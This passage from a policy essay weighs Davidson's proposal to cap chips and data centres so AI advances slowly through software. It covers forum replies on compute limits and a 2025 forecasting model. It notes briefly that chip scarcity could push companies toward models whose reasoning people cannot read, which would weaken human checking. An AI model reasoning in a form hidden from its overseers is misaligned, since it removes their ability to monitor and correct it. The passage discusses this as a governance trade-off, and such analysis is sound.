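### Limiting chips instead

Davidson's alternative is to stop building data centres and chip factories and let AI improve slowly through better software. Extra chips would then not make an explosion in 2040 any faster than one in 2030. Governments could also reverse this policy more easily. If software turned out to be more dangerous, they could allow more data centres, whereas a government that had let hardware grow first would have to destroy enormously valuable data centres to switch.

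This approach has drawbacks, and Davidson favours it only tentatively. With plenty of chips, companies can get high performance from very large models that reason in ordinary language, which people can check. With fewer chips, they would have more reason to use smaller models that reason in a form people cannot read. Better software is also easier for a secret project to steal than a data centre full of chips.

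Others would restrict hardware further. In the discussion under the AI Futures Project's announcement, one participant thought that tight limits on compute, with work on algorithms still allowed, would often mean a delay of 15 to 30 years. Another proposed destroying the most advanced chip factories and the machines they use. He expected that if the deal then failed, rebuilding the industry and training leading AIs again would take 10 to 20 years.

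A member of the project replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better. He worried, though, that a secret project with 100,000 chips, which would give a country little advantage under Plan A, might give it a large one in a world with few other chips. Another reply was that a long delay would achieve less if people could not use advanced AIs for useful work in the meantime.

How much a limit on chips would slow progress depends on whether AI researchers can make up for a shortage of compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses a model in which investment in compute also drives algorithmic progress. In this model, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the length of tasks that AIs can complete. But the model assumes that software alone cannot produce an explosion.

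If σ is 0.5 and staff and chips are in balance, stopping the growth of chips would limit even superhuman AI researchers to about twice the human pace. But if AIs like AutomatedCorp's would be twenty times as fast as people with the same chips, a hardware freeze would not change that ratio. Governments would then also have to restrict automated research to keep Davidson's improvement through software slow.
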